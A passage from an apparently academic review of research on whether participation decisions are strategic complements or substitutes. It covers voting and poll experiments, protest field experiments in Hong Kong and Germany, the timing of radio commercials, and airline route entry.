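| Cost of 50 cents: observed | 27% | 52% |

Agranov and colleagues also asked subjects to predict the result. After a perfect poll, 26 per cent voted when they expected to lose by two or more votes, and 59 per cent when they expected a close result. Among those who expected to win by two or more, 55 per cent voted in the last ten rounds. Turnout thus follows the rising half of the hump but barely falls when subjects expect to win. Mistaken beliefs don't explain this, since predictions after a poll were fairly accurate.

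In theory, polls do harm because they raise the minority's turnout and make it more likely to win. In this experiment, the colour that most of the group preferred won somewhat more often after a poll, and average earnings did not fall.

Duffy and Tavits found a similar departure from the theory. In theory, the group that would win a tie should have had slightly lower turnout, but it had higher turnout in all seven sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Großer and Schram (2008) found that polls raised turnout, and that turnout was very high when the poll showed equal support, which fits the prediction about closeness. Agranov and colleagues report that majority supporters voted more in Großer and Schram's experiment too.

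If people never vote less because their side is further ahead, turnout is a complement within each side and a substitute between sides, in the sense that no one is discouraged by teammates' turnout or encouraged by opponents'. Ranking abstaining above voting for one side then turns the whole game into one of complements. This pattern is an inference from how turnout varied with the expected lead, since the experiment did not vary other players' turnout directly.

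### Close races outside the laboratory

In real elections, close races also attract more campaigning and news coverage, so higher turnout in them does not show that voters care about being pivotal. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, changed voters' beliefs about closeness without changing the campaign. Before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 American states, they showed some voters a close poll (an average lead of 2.3 percentage points) and others a lopsided one (an average lead of 16.3 points).

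The median voter initially put the chance of a margin under 100 votes at 10 per cent, though only about one in a thousand such elections since 1950 had been that close. Seeing a close poll raised the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. Turnout in official records was almost identical, however, at 71.9 per cent after a close poll and 72.1 per cent after a lopsided one. In 2014, Gerber and colleagues sent postcards with poll results to about 125,000 people. With 95 per cent confidence, the results rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 points from a close poll compared with a lopsided one.

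Enos and Fowler studied a rerun election for a seat in the Massachusetts state house, after the previous vote had ended in an exact tie. Phone calls telling people about the tie had no effect on turnout, except perhaps among frequent voters.

These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Gerber and colleagues assume that a margin under 100 votes gives each voter roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal. A rise of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of such a margin therefore raises a voter's chance of being pivotal by 1 in 4,000. To someone who values victory at $1,000, that increase is worth 25 cents.

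Closer polls did raise turnout in Switzerland. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used daily records of postal votes in Geneva and the release dates of national polls on federal referendums. Turnout rose sharply just after the release of a closer poll, with no sign of a difference beforehand. They also found that introducing polls had larger effects in places whose politics were unlike the country's, where local opinion had been a poor guide to the national result. This suggests that polls affected turnout by changing beliefs about closeness.

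A published poll reaches everyone at once, while Gerber and colleagues informed scattered individuals. The theory gives no obvious reason why a poll would have a much larger effect when everyone reads it. But a public poll can also prompt campaigners to work harder and friends to urge one another to vote, which may explain part of the difference.

### Noise, winning and duty

One explanation of turnout that the theory cannot account for is that people compare costs and benefits imprecisely. In the version that Levine and Palfrey fitted to their data, the probability of voting is

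1 / (1 + e^(λ(c − p)))

Here c is the cost of voting and p its expected benefit, both as shares of the prize, and a higher λ means more precise choices. At Levine and Palfrey's estimate of λ = 7, someone whose vote cannot affect the result still votes 41 per cent of the time if the cost is 5 per cent of the prize. Noise pulls turnout towards one half, so it can explain why Levine and Palfrey saw fewer votes than predicted in small electorates and more than predicted in large ones.

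Noise of this size does not fully explain turnout. With λ at 7 and a cost of 18 per cent, people who put their chance of being pivotal at one half should vote about 90 per cent of the time, but Duffy and Tavits's subjects responded much more weakly to their beliefs. Kuo and Wang found that noise accounted for only part of the high turnout in their experiment. Noise also can't explain why people who expect a big win vote more than people who expect a big defeat, since both groups' votes are about equally unlikely to matter.

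That difference is the main evidence that people like to vote for a winner. Agranov and colleagues estimated the bonus for doing so that best explained each subject's choices. The choices of more than 30 per cent of subjects could be explained without one. A model with two types of subject, whose bonuses were about 5 and 25 per cent of the $2 prize, fitted 78 per cent of decisions. A subject of the second type who is sure of a landslide win gains 50 cents by voting, which is more than the lower cost of voting and equal to the higher one.

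The bonus was estimated from the same choices it is used to explain, and the experiment could not separate a taste for winning from a taste for siding with the majority. Subjects were also more likely to vote if they had voted and won in the previous round, so some may have repeated what had gone well. In Switzerland, Bursztyn and colleagues found that close polls raised the underdog's share of the vote. A taste for winning could contribute to this, because in a closer race the underdog's supporters have more hope of voting for a winner and the favourite's supporters have less.

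Duty is a reason to vote even when one vote cannot matter. It could explain why turnout is high in large electorates and why it did not respond to Gerber and colleagues' polls. It is less likely to explain the extra votes in experiments where subjects buy "tokens". Palfrey and Rosenthal objected in 1983 that a fixed sense of duty does not explain why more Americans vote in presidential years than in others.

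In a later theory by Feddersen and Sandroni, duty depends on how close the race is. People follow the rule that would be best if everyone who shared their views followed it, and that rule requires more of them to vote in a close race. The Swiss results fit this theory better than the American ones do. Agranov and colleagues found little sign of ethical voting in the laboratory. After they controlled for the lead subjects expected, subjects' estimates of how many people supported each side explained little about who voted.

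## Marches, rallies and petitions: field experiments on beliefs

People at a crowded protest may have come because others did, or each may have come separately because of the same grievance, and the size of the crowd does not show which. Researchers have found that protest increased in Russia as a social network spread and in Africa as mobile phones did, and that Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did. But *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that each of these findings combines several influences. Someone with a phone or a politically active classmate may also learn where to go and what the government has done. To isolate the effect of expected turnout, researchers have to change what people believe about it without changing much else.

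### The Hong Kong march of 2016

Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule on 1 July 1997, and its democrats made a tradition of marching on the anniversary. In 2003, about half a million people marched against a proposed security law, which the government then withdrew. The march that Cantoni and colleagues studied drew only about 26,000 people. The marchers denounced the territory's chief executive and sought support for democratic parties before an election.

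Their subjects were 1,234 local students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who each answered three online surveys:

1. A week before the march, students said whether they planned to go. They also guessed what percentage of the students in the study planned to go, and what percentage actually would. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar.
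2. On the day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students that 17 per cent of those surveyed planned to go. All the students then guessed actual attendance again.
3. Two weeks after the march, students reported whether they had gone.

The 17 per cent figure was good news to some students and bad news to others, so Cantoni and colleagues divided the students by their first guess about plans. The figure raised expected attendance by about 4.5 percentage points among those who had guessed too low, and reduced it by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high. Turnout moved in the opposite direction in both groups:

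| Students who marched | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First guess below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| First guess above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Learning the figure reduced turnout by 2.1 percentage points, or about three-fifths, among students who had guessed too low, and raised it by 6.4 points among those who had guessed too high. For comparison, Cantoni and colleagues cite an American experiment in which mailings brought out about 1 per cent of people who would not otherwise have voted, and home visits brought out about 16 per cent.

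Cantoni and colleagues combined both groups and divided the change in turnout by the change in beliefs. They estimated that a student who expected attendance to be one percentage point higher was about 0.55 percentage points less likely to go. They concluded that the students were playing a game of strategic substitutes, and that models of protest should not start by assuming complements.

### How firm the result is

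Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so a few decisions could have changed the result. If five of the 113 uninformed students with high guesses had marched instead of one, the rise in that group would have been only 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues checked their statistical tests by reassigning the students to imaginary treatment and control groups 10,000 times, and found much the same levels of significance. The rise among students with high guesses is strongly significant, but the fall among those with low guesses is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

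Students reported their own attendance, and they might have hidden their participation in a protest against the authorities. To test the students' honesty on other subjects, the researchers asked some of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that no answer revealed a particular opinion, and asked others directly. The two methods gave similar results for three sensitive opinions, including support for Hong Kong's independence. Only support for political violence was clearly higher when students could hide their individual answers. It therefore seems unlikely that many lied about attending a peaceful march.

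A harder problem is that Cantoni and colleagues randomised the information but not the students' first guesses. About 26 per cent of students with high guesses had planned to march, compared with 14 per cent of those with low guesses. Keen students might react differently to any message about the march, whatever it did to their expectations. The researchers therefore predicted each student's guess from 47 characteristics. The effect of the information still varied with the part of the guess that these characteristics did not explain. This makes it less likely that keenness explains the result, although some unmeasured difference between the groups could still matter.

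The 17 per cent figure was also a poor forecast, as stated intentions can be. It accurately described the students' plans, but only 3 per cent went. Students with low guesses at first expected about 6 per cent to attend, and those who learned the figure raised their estimate to about 13 per cent. True information about plans therefore made their beliefs about attendance less accurate. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which needed only to change expectations.

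### Why a smaller march might attract people

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for their result and have some evidence for each. One is that a march produces a shared benefit once enough people attend, such as proof that the movement is still active, so each person is less needed when others come. Consistent with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march than others with similar political views. Shadmehr's account of modest goals explains the result in the same way.

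Another possibility is that students feared a crackdown. They thought the authorities were more likely to use violence against a larger protest. But a larger crowd also spreads the danger among more people, so this fear discourages people only if the greater chance of a crackdown outweighs that protection.

Finally, marching may show others what kind of person one is, and attending a small march is stronger evidence of commitment. Students who marched after learning that fewer others planned to go had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than the marchers in the control group. In a survey of 59 people who attended the 2017 march, 27 said one reason they went was that political activity was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they had believed the march would produce political change.

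Cantoni and colleagues' evidence about friends also bears on Clara and David's problem. The students who dropped out when they expected a bigger march tended to have more radical friends. If people had stayed away because a larger revolt might succeed on terms they disliked, we would expect the opposite pattern, with moderates dropping out.

It is less clear which other protests should resemble this one. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, an earlier version of the paper, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017) described Hong Kong's movement as being in its early stages and expected substitutes in small protests led by a committed core. In the published article, they describe the marches as part of a long-running movement and expect substitutes in such movements where the government tolerates some dissent. They expect complements in one-off uprisings that will either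 topple a dictator or be crushed. Both descriptions are defensible, and data from a single march cannot show which of its features produced the result.

### The most likely turnout and the average turnout

Canen and Chakraborty (2023), in *Belief elicitation in political protest experiments*, question whether the students' guesses measured the right thing. A student's belief about turnout is a set of possibilities, each with its own probability. How the researchers pay for a guess determines which single-number summary of those possibilities a student should report.

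Suppose a student thinks that attendance will be 10, 20 or 50 per cent, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Her best answer depends on the payment rule:

| Payment rule | Best answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for a guess within 2 points | 10% | Most likely value |
| Payment falls in proportion to the error | 20% | Median |
| Payment falls with the square of the error | 25% | Average |

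The Hong Kong experiment paid a fixed bonus, so students who wanted the money should have reported the value they thought most likely. They may care more about the average when deciding whether to march.

The student's most likely value and her average can move in opposite directions. Suppose she learns something that rules out 50 per cent, and now gives 10 per cent a probability of 0.4 and 20 per cent a probability of 0.6. Her most likely value has risen from 10 to 20, but her average has fallen from 25 to 16. If she marches only when her average is at least 20 per cent, she now stays at home. Marching is a strategic complement for her, because she goes when she expects more people to march. But a researcher who recorded only her most likely value would see it rise while her participation fell, and would infer that marching is a strategic substitute.

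The Hong Kong result is open to this criticism because it depends on dividing students by their guesses. Without that division, there is no real difference in turnout: 3.1 per cent of informed students marched, and 2.7 per cent of uninformed ones. The conclusion comes entirely from matching changes in turnout with the direction in which beliefs moved.

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of their article, build a model in which marching is a complement by construction but the data appear to show substitutes. Everyone marches if they expect average attendance above 16.5 per cent. The model has two groups, whose beliefs change as follows when they learn the 17 per cent figure:

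| | Most likely attendance | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% → 17% | 16.45% → 17% |
| Group 2 | 5% → 17% | 10% → 12.7% |

Group 1 starts to march because its average rises above 16.5 per cent, even though its reported belief falls. This reproduces the higher turnout among students who had guessed too high. But group 2 stays at home before and after the news, so the model does not reproduce the lower turnout among students who had guessed too low. It could do so only if some students had beliefs like those in the example with three possible turnouts.

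To see how common such reversals might be, Canen and Chakraborty fitted beta distributions, a family of smooth, single-peaked probability distributions, to the students' guesses. In their simulation, the average and the most likely value moved in opposite directions for 34.8 per cent of beliefs. They call the exercise illustrative and do not dispute the original regressions. The figure depends on the shapes they assumed, because each student gave only one number, not a full distribution.

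The simulation also casts doubt on only part of the Hong Kong result. In the distributions it uses, the average always lies between the most likely value and 50 per cent. If a student's most likely value is above 17 per cent, the average is therefore also above 17 per cent, and the news lowers both. All the simulated reversals must come from students who guessed below 17 per cent, for whom the original evidence was weaker.

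The stronger result would be reversed only if many students with high guesses had beliefs like those of group 1. For example, a student might think there is a 40 per cent chance that attendance will be exactly 35 per cent, and otherwise expect it to be between 0 and 8 per cent. Her best guess would be 35 per cent, but the average of her beliefs would be about 16 per cent. Someone might hold such beliefs, perhaps because she thinks a march attracts either many people or very few, but they seem unlikely to be common enough to explain the whole effect.

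Cantoni and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They noted that their rule rewarded guessing the most likely value, which equals the average if a belief is symmetric and has a single peak. They also reported that the average and the most common value of the students' guesses about plans were both close to the truth. Canen and Chakraborty correctly answer that this compares guesses across students and cannot show whether any one student's belief is symmetric.

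Measuring the average would have been an improvement, but it may not be the right summary either. If people care about being pivotal, the probability of each possible turnout matters, not only the average. In the eleven-person project, a member who is sure that each of the other ten will join with probability 0.3 has a 27 per cent chance of being pivotal. If she instead thinks that this probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, she expects the same average turnout, but her chance of being pivotal is only about 9 per cent. News that made her more certain could therefore lead her to join without changing the turnout she expects. The 17 per cent figure did bring students' guesses closer together, so it may also have made individual students more certain.

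### Rallies on opposite sides

*Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) uses a different design, which does not divide people by their earlier guesses. It studies two German rallies by the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-rallies. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 supporters of the two sides who lived within 80 kilometres of one of the cities.

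The researchers collected forecasts from police, organisers, journalists and academics, then gave each respondent a randomly chosen high or low forecast for each side. In Berlin the forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000, and in Erfurt they were 1,000 and 3,000. Respondents then said how likely they were to attend.

A high forecast for their own side made left-wing supporters 5.8 percentage points (23 per cent) more likely to say they would certainly attend, and right-wing supporters 6.1 points (15 per cent) less likely. By these measures, rallying was a complement for the left and a substitute for the right, although both groups received the same kind of information about the same events.

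The payment-rule problem is less serious here. Hager and colleagues did not reward accurate guesses, so, as Canen and Chakraborty note, it is unclear which feature of their beliefs respondents reported. But in the main comparison, a forecast of 10,000 instead of 5,000 should raise the most likely value, the median and the average, so the sign of the response is probably reliable whichever one they reported.

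However, the study measured intentions to attend rather than attendance. The Hong Kong students' experience suggests that a six-point change in intentions may not mean a six-point change in turnout. The supporters might also have answered strategically, for example by exaggerating their commitment when their own side looked weak.

Hager and colleagues looked for differences between the two sides that could explain their opposite responses. Left-wing activists knew more people who had been to rallies and were more likely to say they enjoyed taking part. The two sides did not differ in attitudes to risk, competitiveness or beliefs about whether protest works. Someone who goes partly for the company has more reason to attend a large rally, so a social explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary friendship or enjoyment experimentally. The left-wing rallies were also a response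 to the right-wing ones, so the difference may have more to do with the events than with the people.

Neither side responded clearly to the forecast of its opponents' turnout. In an election, the other side's turnout matters because it affects who wins, but no count decides the outcome of a rally. People may judge their own rally by its size or atmosphere and pay little attention to the opposing one.

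### Canvassers, climate protesters and petitioners

The same four researchers also worked with a large European party during a national election campaign for *Political Activists as Free-Riders*. A party survey told randomly chosen supporters how many of their peers intended to canvass for votes. Those who learned that more peers would canvass than they had thought became less willing to canvass themselves, and actually did less of it. Hager and colleagues report no such response among activists with stronger social ties to the party.

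Canvassing is a natural example of strategic substitutes. A street needs only one visit, so each extra canvasser leaves less useful work for the next. A march has no fixed amount of work, so free-riding is harder to explain there.

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, found that participation decisions in a Fridays for Future climate protest were strategic substitutes. Two weeks before the protest, they recruited 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities and asked how many of the other respondents they thought would take part. They gave randomly chosen respondents information that changed this belief, and later asked respondents whether they had gone. A belief that was one percentage point higher made the average respondent 0.67 percentage points less likely to take part.

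That is close to the Hong Kong estimate of 0.55, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The climate study did not pay for accurate guesses, because the researchers feared that payment would make respondents feel less honour-bound to tell the truth. The party's campaign team had also objected, expecting its supporters to find payments strange. Canen and Chakraborty sympathise with these reasons, but argue that without payment a reported number could be the most likely value, the average or something else. Because the climate estimate is a response per point of reported belief, this ambiguity makes its size hard to interpret.

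The response can also depend on what people are asked to do. In an experiment on activism in India, information about others' activism led more people to sign a petition but did not change how much they donated. A petition usually achieves little without many names, whereas an organisation can use a donation even if few others give. This would make signing more of a complement than donating. But signing also takes almost no effort, while donating costs money, so the information may have been strong enough to change the easier decision but not the harder one.

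### Marching with friends

All these experiments told people about strangers or distant acquaintances. Friends may affect people differently, because someone who feels unnecessary in a crowd of 100,000 may still not want to let a friend march alone. In the 2017 version of their paper, Cantoni and colleagues suggested that the same students might treat their own marching as a substitute for the wider public's and a complement to their close friends'.

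Their experiment could not test this. Students probably already knew whether their close friends would march, so they learned little about that from the 17 per cent figure. The information had a larger effect on turnout among students who expected a close friend to go. Cantoni and colleagues took this to mean that such students were closer to undecided, not that friendship itself produced substitutes.

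A later experiment on the same movement changed friends' attendance directly. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, offered randomly chosen Hong Kong students money to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which required them to attend. The researchers also varied how many students in each subject and year group received the offer. They then observed who marched in 2018, when they offered no such payment.

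Students who had been offered payment were more likely to march again a year later, but only if enough of their fellow students had received the offer too. Bursztyn and colleagues concluded that mobilising whole social networks matters for keeping people involved.

This is evidence of a kind of complementarity. However, it shows whether attending together makes people more likely to return, while the 2016 experiment tested whether a student is more likely to attend a march if she expects others at that same march. Students who attended with classmates might have enjoyed the day more, made new friends or begun to see themselves as activists. Any of these could bring them back in 2018, even if they would still prefer to leave the marching to others on the day.

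Both findings can therefore be true of the same person. Suppose a student's payoff from marching rises by 3 if her friend comes and falls by 1 for every additional 10,000 strangers she expects. She becomes more willing to march if an organiser persuades her friend to come, and less willing if the organiser announces a larger crowd.

### What an average response measures

An estimate such as the 0.55 from Hong Kong is an average over people who may respond in opposite ways. If news of a larger march kept 12 in every 100 students at home, brought out another 8 and had no effect on the other 80, turnout would fall by four points. A researcher would report substitutes, although 8 of the 20 who reacted treated marching as a complement. In Germany, separating the two sides revealed a rise of 5.8 points in one and a fall of 6.1 in the other. A pooled sample with equal numbers from each side would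 have shown almost no average response.

The estimate also can't hold over a wide range of expected turnout. About 3 per cent of students marched, so at a rate of 0.55, raising everyone's expectations by ten points would reduce turnout by 5.5 points, to below zero. Cantoni and colleagues acknowledge that the response to others' turnout could change sign at a different level of participation, even at the same march.

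Students in Hong Kong also expected a high turnout. Before the march, they guessed on average that about 155,000 people would attend, roughly six times the true number. If they thought the movement needed 50,000 marchers to be taken seriously, most of them would have believed it had more than enough. If they had expected only 20,000, the same news about their classmates might have made the target seem reachable and led more of them to march. The experiment is therefore compatible with a gain from marching that first rises with turnout and then falls.

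Students who learn that many classmates plan to march may also infer that the movement is popular. Cantoni and colleagues argue that this inference would make students more willing to go, and so would make students' choices look like complements. On that view, the true substitutability is even stronger than the paper's estimate.

Popularity could also have the opposite effect. A student who learns that few others plan to march may fear that the movement is dying and go in order to save it, while one who learns that many plan to march may decide that the movement will manage without her this year. Her reaction would then depend on her beliefs about the movement's future as well as on the turnout she expects that afternoon. Cantoni and colleagues count this concern for the movement's survival as one source of strategic substitutes. But the slope of the gain from participating holds everything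 except turnout fixed, so finding it requires separating her reaction to expected turnout from her reaction to the movement's prospects.

One way to separate the effect of crowd size from the effect of beliefs about support would be to change turnout for a reason unrelated to the movement. If a railway closure keeps marchers from another district at home, a student learns that the crowd will be smaller but not that fewer people support the movement. If she becomes more willing to go, that is better evidence of substitutes than the same response to a survey of people's plans.

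## Radio commercial breaks: inferring the sign from observed choices

Researchers often have only a record of what players did, and cannot change what players believe about one another as the experimenters did before the marches. Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, used such a record for American music stations to infer whether stations want to air their commercials at the same time.

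Here, participating means airing commercials in a particular slot, such as five minutes before the hour. A listener who dislikes advertisements may try another station, but gains nothing if that station is airing them too. This gives stations a reason to take their breaks together. But if every station does so, the listener may put on a CD instead, which gives stations a reason to take breaks at different times. Advertisers would like the breaks to coincide, but stations may not, because they care about their average audience over the whole programme.

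Stations also have private information. Songs and news items rarely end exactly on time, and a presenter knows whether the current hour is running early or late, but rival stations do not.

### Why switching between equilibria matters

Suppose two stations have independent private signals and always play the same equilibrium, in which each chooses the slot with probability 0.5. They then choose it together 25 per cent of the time, however much they want their breaks to coincide. Each station responds to the probability that the other will choose the slot, not to its actual choice, so their choices are uncorrelated.

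Now suppose a station's gain from choosing the slot is −1.4 + 2.8p plus a private amount drawn from a standard normal distribution, where p is the probability that the other station chooses the slot. The stations' actions are complements. In one equilibrium each station chooses the slot with probability 0.2, and in another each chooses it with probability 0.8. If half of all markets are in each equilibrium, both stations choose the slot in 34 per cent of cases (the average of 0.04 and 0.64). Each station chooses it half the time overall, so if their choices were independent, both would choose it in only 25 per cent of cases.

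If the gain is 1.4 − 2.8p instead, the actions are substitutes. In some equilibria, one station chooses the slot with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If each station has the higher probability in half of the markets, both choose the slot only 16 per cent of the time.

De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, turned this idea into a general test. In their model, a player's gain from participating is u + δD − ε, where D is the number of other participants, ε is the player's private cost and δ is the interaction effect whose sign the researcher wants. If m is the number of others the player expects, the player participates with probability

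p = F(u + δm)

where F(z) is the probability that the private cost is below z. Between equilibria of the same game, only p and m can change. If δ is positive, p is higher in the equilibria where m is higher, and if δ is negative, p is lower there. Choices are independent within each equilibrium, so any correlation between a player's choice and the number of other participants comes from these differences between equilibria and has the same sign as δ.

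The researcher does not need to know the shape of F, the number of equilibria or how often players use each one. With three or more players, the test can also identify different signs for different players. But a pair like the trendsetter and the imitator never produces a correlation, because a two-player game of this kind has only one equilibrium when the two players' δs have opposite signs.

### What the stations did

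Sweeting estimated a model in which all stations in a market have the same incentives and behave alike. The stations preferred to air commercials at the same time, though their coordination was far from perfect. The preference was stronger during commuting hours and in smaller markets.

De Paula and Tang checked these findings without assuming that stations are alike. In the 2011 working-paper version, they used Sweeting's data for 59 days in 2001 and looked at whether each market's three largest stations were airing a commercial at five minutes before the hour. The stations were doing so in 28 per cent of about 78,000 observations. The table gives a statistic that measures how strongly the data contradict a single equilibrium. Values above about 7.8 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

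| | Noon–1 pm | 4–5 pm | 5–6 pm | 9–10 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 3.9 | 13.5 | 21.4 | 4.2 |
| Largest third | 0.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Middle third | 0.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Smallest third | 5.0 | 19.1 | 26.1 | 2.9 |

In the two afternoon drive-time hours, the correlations were positive and significant for all three stations, which indicates complements. When de Paula and Tang divided the markets by size, the effect was significant only in the smallest third.

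The pattern makes sense if drivers are less likely than other listeners to switch the radio off. Smaller markets also have fewer stations outside the top three that a listener could switch to. But the statistic does not measure the strength of the incentive, because it also depends on how far apart the equilibria are and how evenly the markets are divided between them.

### When there is only one equilibrium

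The low figures at noon and in the evening do not show that stations ignored each other then. If the gain in the example were −1.2 + 2.4p, the actions would still be strong complements, but in the only equilibrium each station would choose the slot with probability 0.5. The correlation between their choices would be zero, as it would be if they ignored each other. It would also be zero if the gain were −1.4 + 2.8p and every market had settled on the equilibrium in which each station chooses the slot with probability 0.8. Both stations would then choose the slot 64 per cent of the time, as independence predicts (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

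De Paula and Tang get round this by finding something that changes the other players' behaviour without affecting the player's own payoff. Suppose station B belongs to a network whose published schedule makes B choose the slot with probability 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the others, whatever station A does. If A's gain is −0.5 + p, where p is the probability that B chooses the slot, A chooses it with probability 0.38 on the first kind of day and 0.62 on the second. Over all days, both choose it about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if their choices were independent. The positive correlation correctly shows that A gains more from the slot when B chooses it too, although each day has only one equilibrium.

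The same correlation is not evidence of how B responds to A, because B is assumed to ignore A. B's own circumstances differ between the two kinds of day, so to learn the sign of B's response, a researcher would need something that changes only A's behaviour.

This version of the test needs a lot of data. In de Paula and Tang's simulations of three-player games with a single equilibrium, the test gave the correct sign between 48 and 99 per cent of the time with 10,000 observed games, depending on the player and the strength of the interaction. It almost never gave the wrong sign.

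### Correlation without interaction

The test's main weakness is its assumption that private signals are independent once the researcher has accounted for what everyone knows. Suppose two stations ignore each other but carry the same news bulletin. On half the days the bulletin ends early, and each station chooses the slot with probability 0.8. On the other days it runs late, and each chooses the slot with probability 0.2. Both choose the slot 34 per cent of the time, the same share as when they wanted to coincide and markets had settled on different equilibria.

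De Paula and Tang remedied this by comparing stations in the same market on different days. They matched the largest station's choice on one day with the second station's choice one day earlier and the third station's choice two days earlier. A bulletin that runs late on Tuesday cannot affect what a station did on Monday. But if a market stays in one equilibrium for months, its stations' choices will still be related across days. The table applies this comparison to the two-station example, assuming that whatever changes daily is independent from one day to the next.

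| Why both stations' probability is sometimes 0.2 and sometimes 0.8 | Both choose the slot, same day | Both choose the slot, different days |
|---|---|---|
| Each market keeps to one equilibrium | 34% | 34% |
| Markets switch between equilibria daily | 34% | 25% |
| Shared news varies daily, no interaction | 34% | 25% |
| Markets differ permanently, no interaction | 34% | 34% |

In the radio data, the statistic for different days was 27.3 between 4 and 5 pm and 10.1 between 5 and 6 pm, and it remained insignificant at noon and in the evening. Shared daily news is therefore unlikely to explain the drive-time result.

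A permanent difference between markets could still explain the pattern, as the last row shows. If local working hours made five to the hour a good time for advertisements in some towns and a bad time in others, stations in the same town would make similar choices even with no incentive to coordinate. De Paula and Tang accounted only for the hour and the size of the market. To fit their results, the difference would have to matter mainly at drive time and in small markets. That is possible, since working hours affect when people drive, but the stations' incentives explain the pattern more directly.

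*Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020) develops another test for cases where private information is correlated. The test requires the researcher to group games into pairs or clusters whose players tend to play the same equilibrium. The paper suggests applying it to married couples' retirement decisions.

### An incentive that rises and then falls

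The test also assumes that δ has one sign for each player at all levels of participation. De Paula and Tang allow the effect of other participants to take different forms, such as one in which only the first of them matters, but the researcher has to know the form in advance.

Otherwise, the test can give the wrong sign, as it can in the eleven-person project. If half of all groups play the equilibrium in which each person joins with probability 0.20, and half play the one with probability 0.42, any two members of a group both join about 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent if their choices were independent. The test would indicate complements, although actions are substitutes at the second equilibrium.

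If groups instead play each of the 330 equilibria with exactly four participants equally often, a given pair of members both join 10.9 per cent of the time. Under independence the figure would be 13.2 per cent, so the test would indicate substitutes. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the inferred sign depends on which equilibria the groups play.

### Comparing choices under different conditions

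In *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025) ask whether any collection of players whose best responses all move in the required direction could have produced the data. This approach does not depend on correlation between players' choices.

The method allows players' payoffs to be correlated in any way and makes no assumption about which equilibrium a group plays. But it assumes that players know one another's payoffs and play a Nash equilibrium without randomising. It also assumes that groups observed under different conditions have the same mix of underlying preferences. That last assumption would fail if, for example, the towns with the most attractive slots also had unusually competitive stations.

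The central condition is the revealed monotonicity axiom. For complements, it requires that a player do no less than before if their own conditions are at least as favourable and every other player does at least as much. Suppose Ann joins a club and Bob does not. The fee then falls for both of them, and Ann no longer joins. Bob was already out, so he cannot be doing less than before, and Ann's decision contradicts complements. But if both had joined at the higher fee and neither joins at the lower one, there is no contradiction, since each may be staying out because the other does.

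A researcher usually sees each pair under only one set of conditions, and so has to compare percentages across conditions. Suppose that only the first person joins in 60 per cent of pairs when the fee is high, and that the first person joins, with or without the second, in 50 per cent of pairs when the fee is low. Then at least 10 per cent of pairs would have to behave as Ann did, with the first person joining alone at the high fee and staying out at the low one. This refutes complements. Data from a single set of conditions cannot refute them, because if only Ann joins, she may simply be keener than Bob.

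In their 2023 working paper, Lazzati and colleagues apply the method to airlines' decisions to serve 7,882 routes in the United States. They treat low-cost carriers as one firm and all other airlines as a second, and classify routes by population and by the size of each firm's presence at the airports. They test whether entry decisions are strategic substitutes and whether a larger population or presence encourages entry. With two firms and eight sets of conditions, there are about 65,000 possible patterns of behaviour, and only 482 of them fit the hypothesis. The data are nevertheless consistent with it (p = 0.138).

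That result alone does not rule out complements, but the percentages in the working paper do for the other airlines. These airlines flew without low-cost competition on 68 per cent of the less populous routes where neither firm had a large presence. If entry decisions were complements, these airlines should have flown at least as often on similar routes where only the low-cost carriers had a larger presence. They flew on 55 per cent of those routes, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

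The evidence about low-cost carriers is less decisive. On less populous routes where only they had a large presence, they flew 44 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent where the other airlines also had a large presence. The difference suggests substitutes but does not refute complements, because the low-cost carriers had flown without competition on only 25 per cent of the first group of routes. If the firms had moved to a worse equilibrium, both might have left some of the routes they shared.

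Lazzati and colleagues also estimate the largest share of routes on which each group of airlines could be ignoring the other. At the 5 per cent significance level, this share is 92 per cent for low-cost carriers and 79 per cent for the other airlines. Both estimates assume that routes differ only in the recorded conditions, not in their underlying mix of preferences. If low-cost carriers are strongest at airports that other airlines find unattractive for separate reasons, the other airlines might stay away from those routes even if they ignored the competition.
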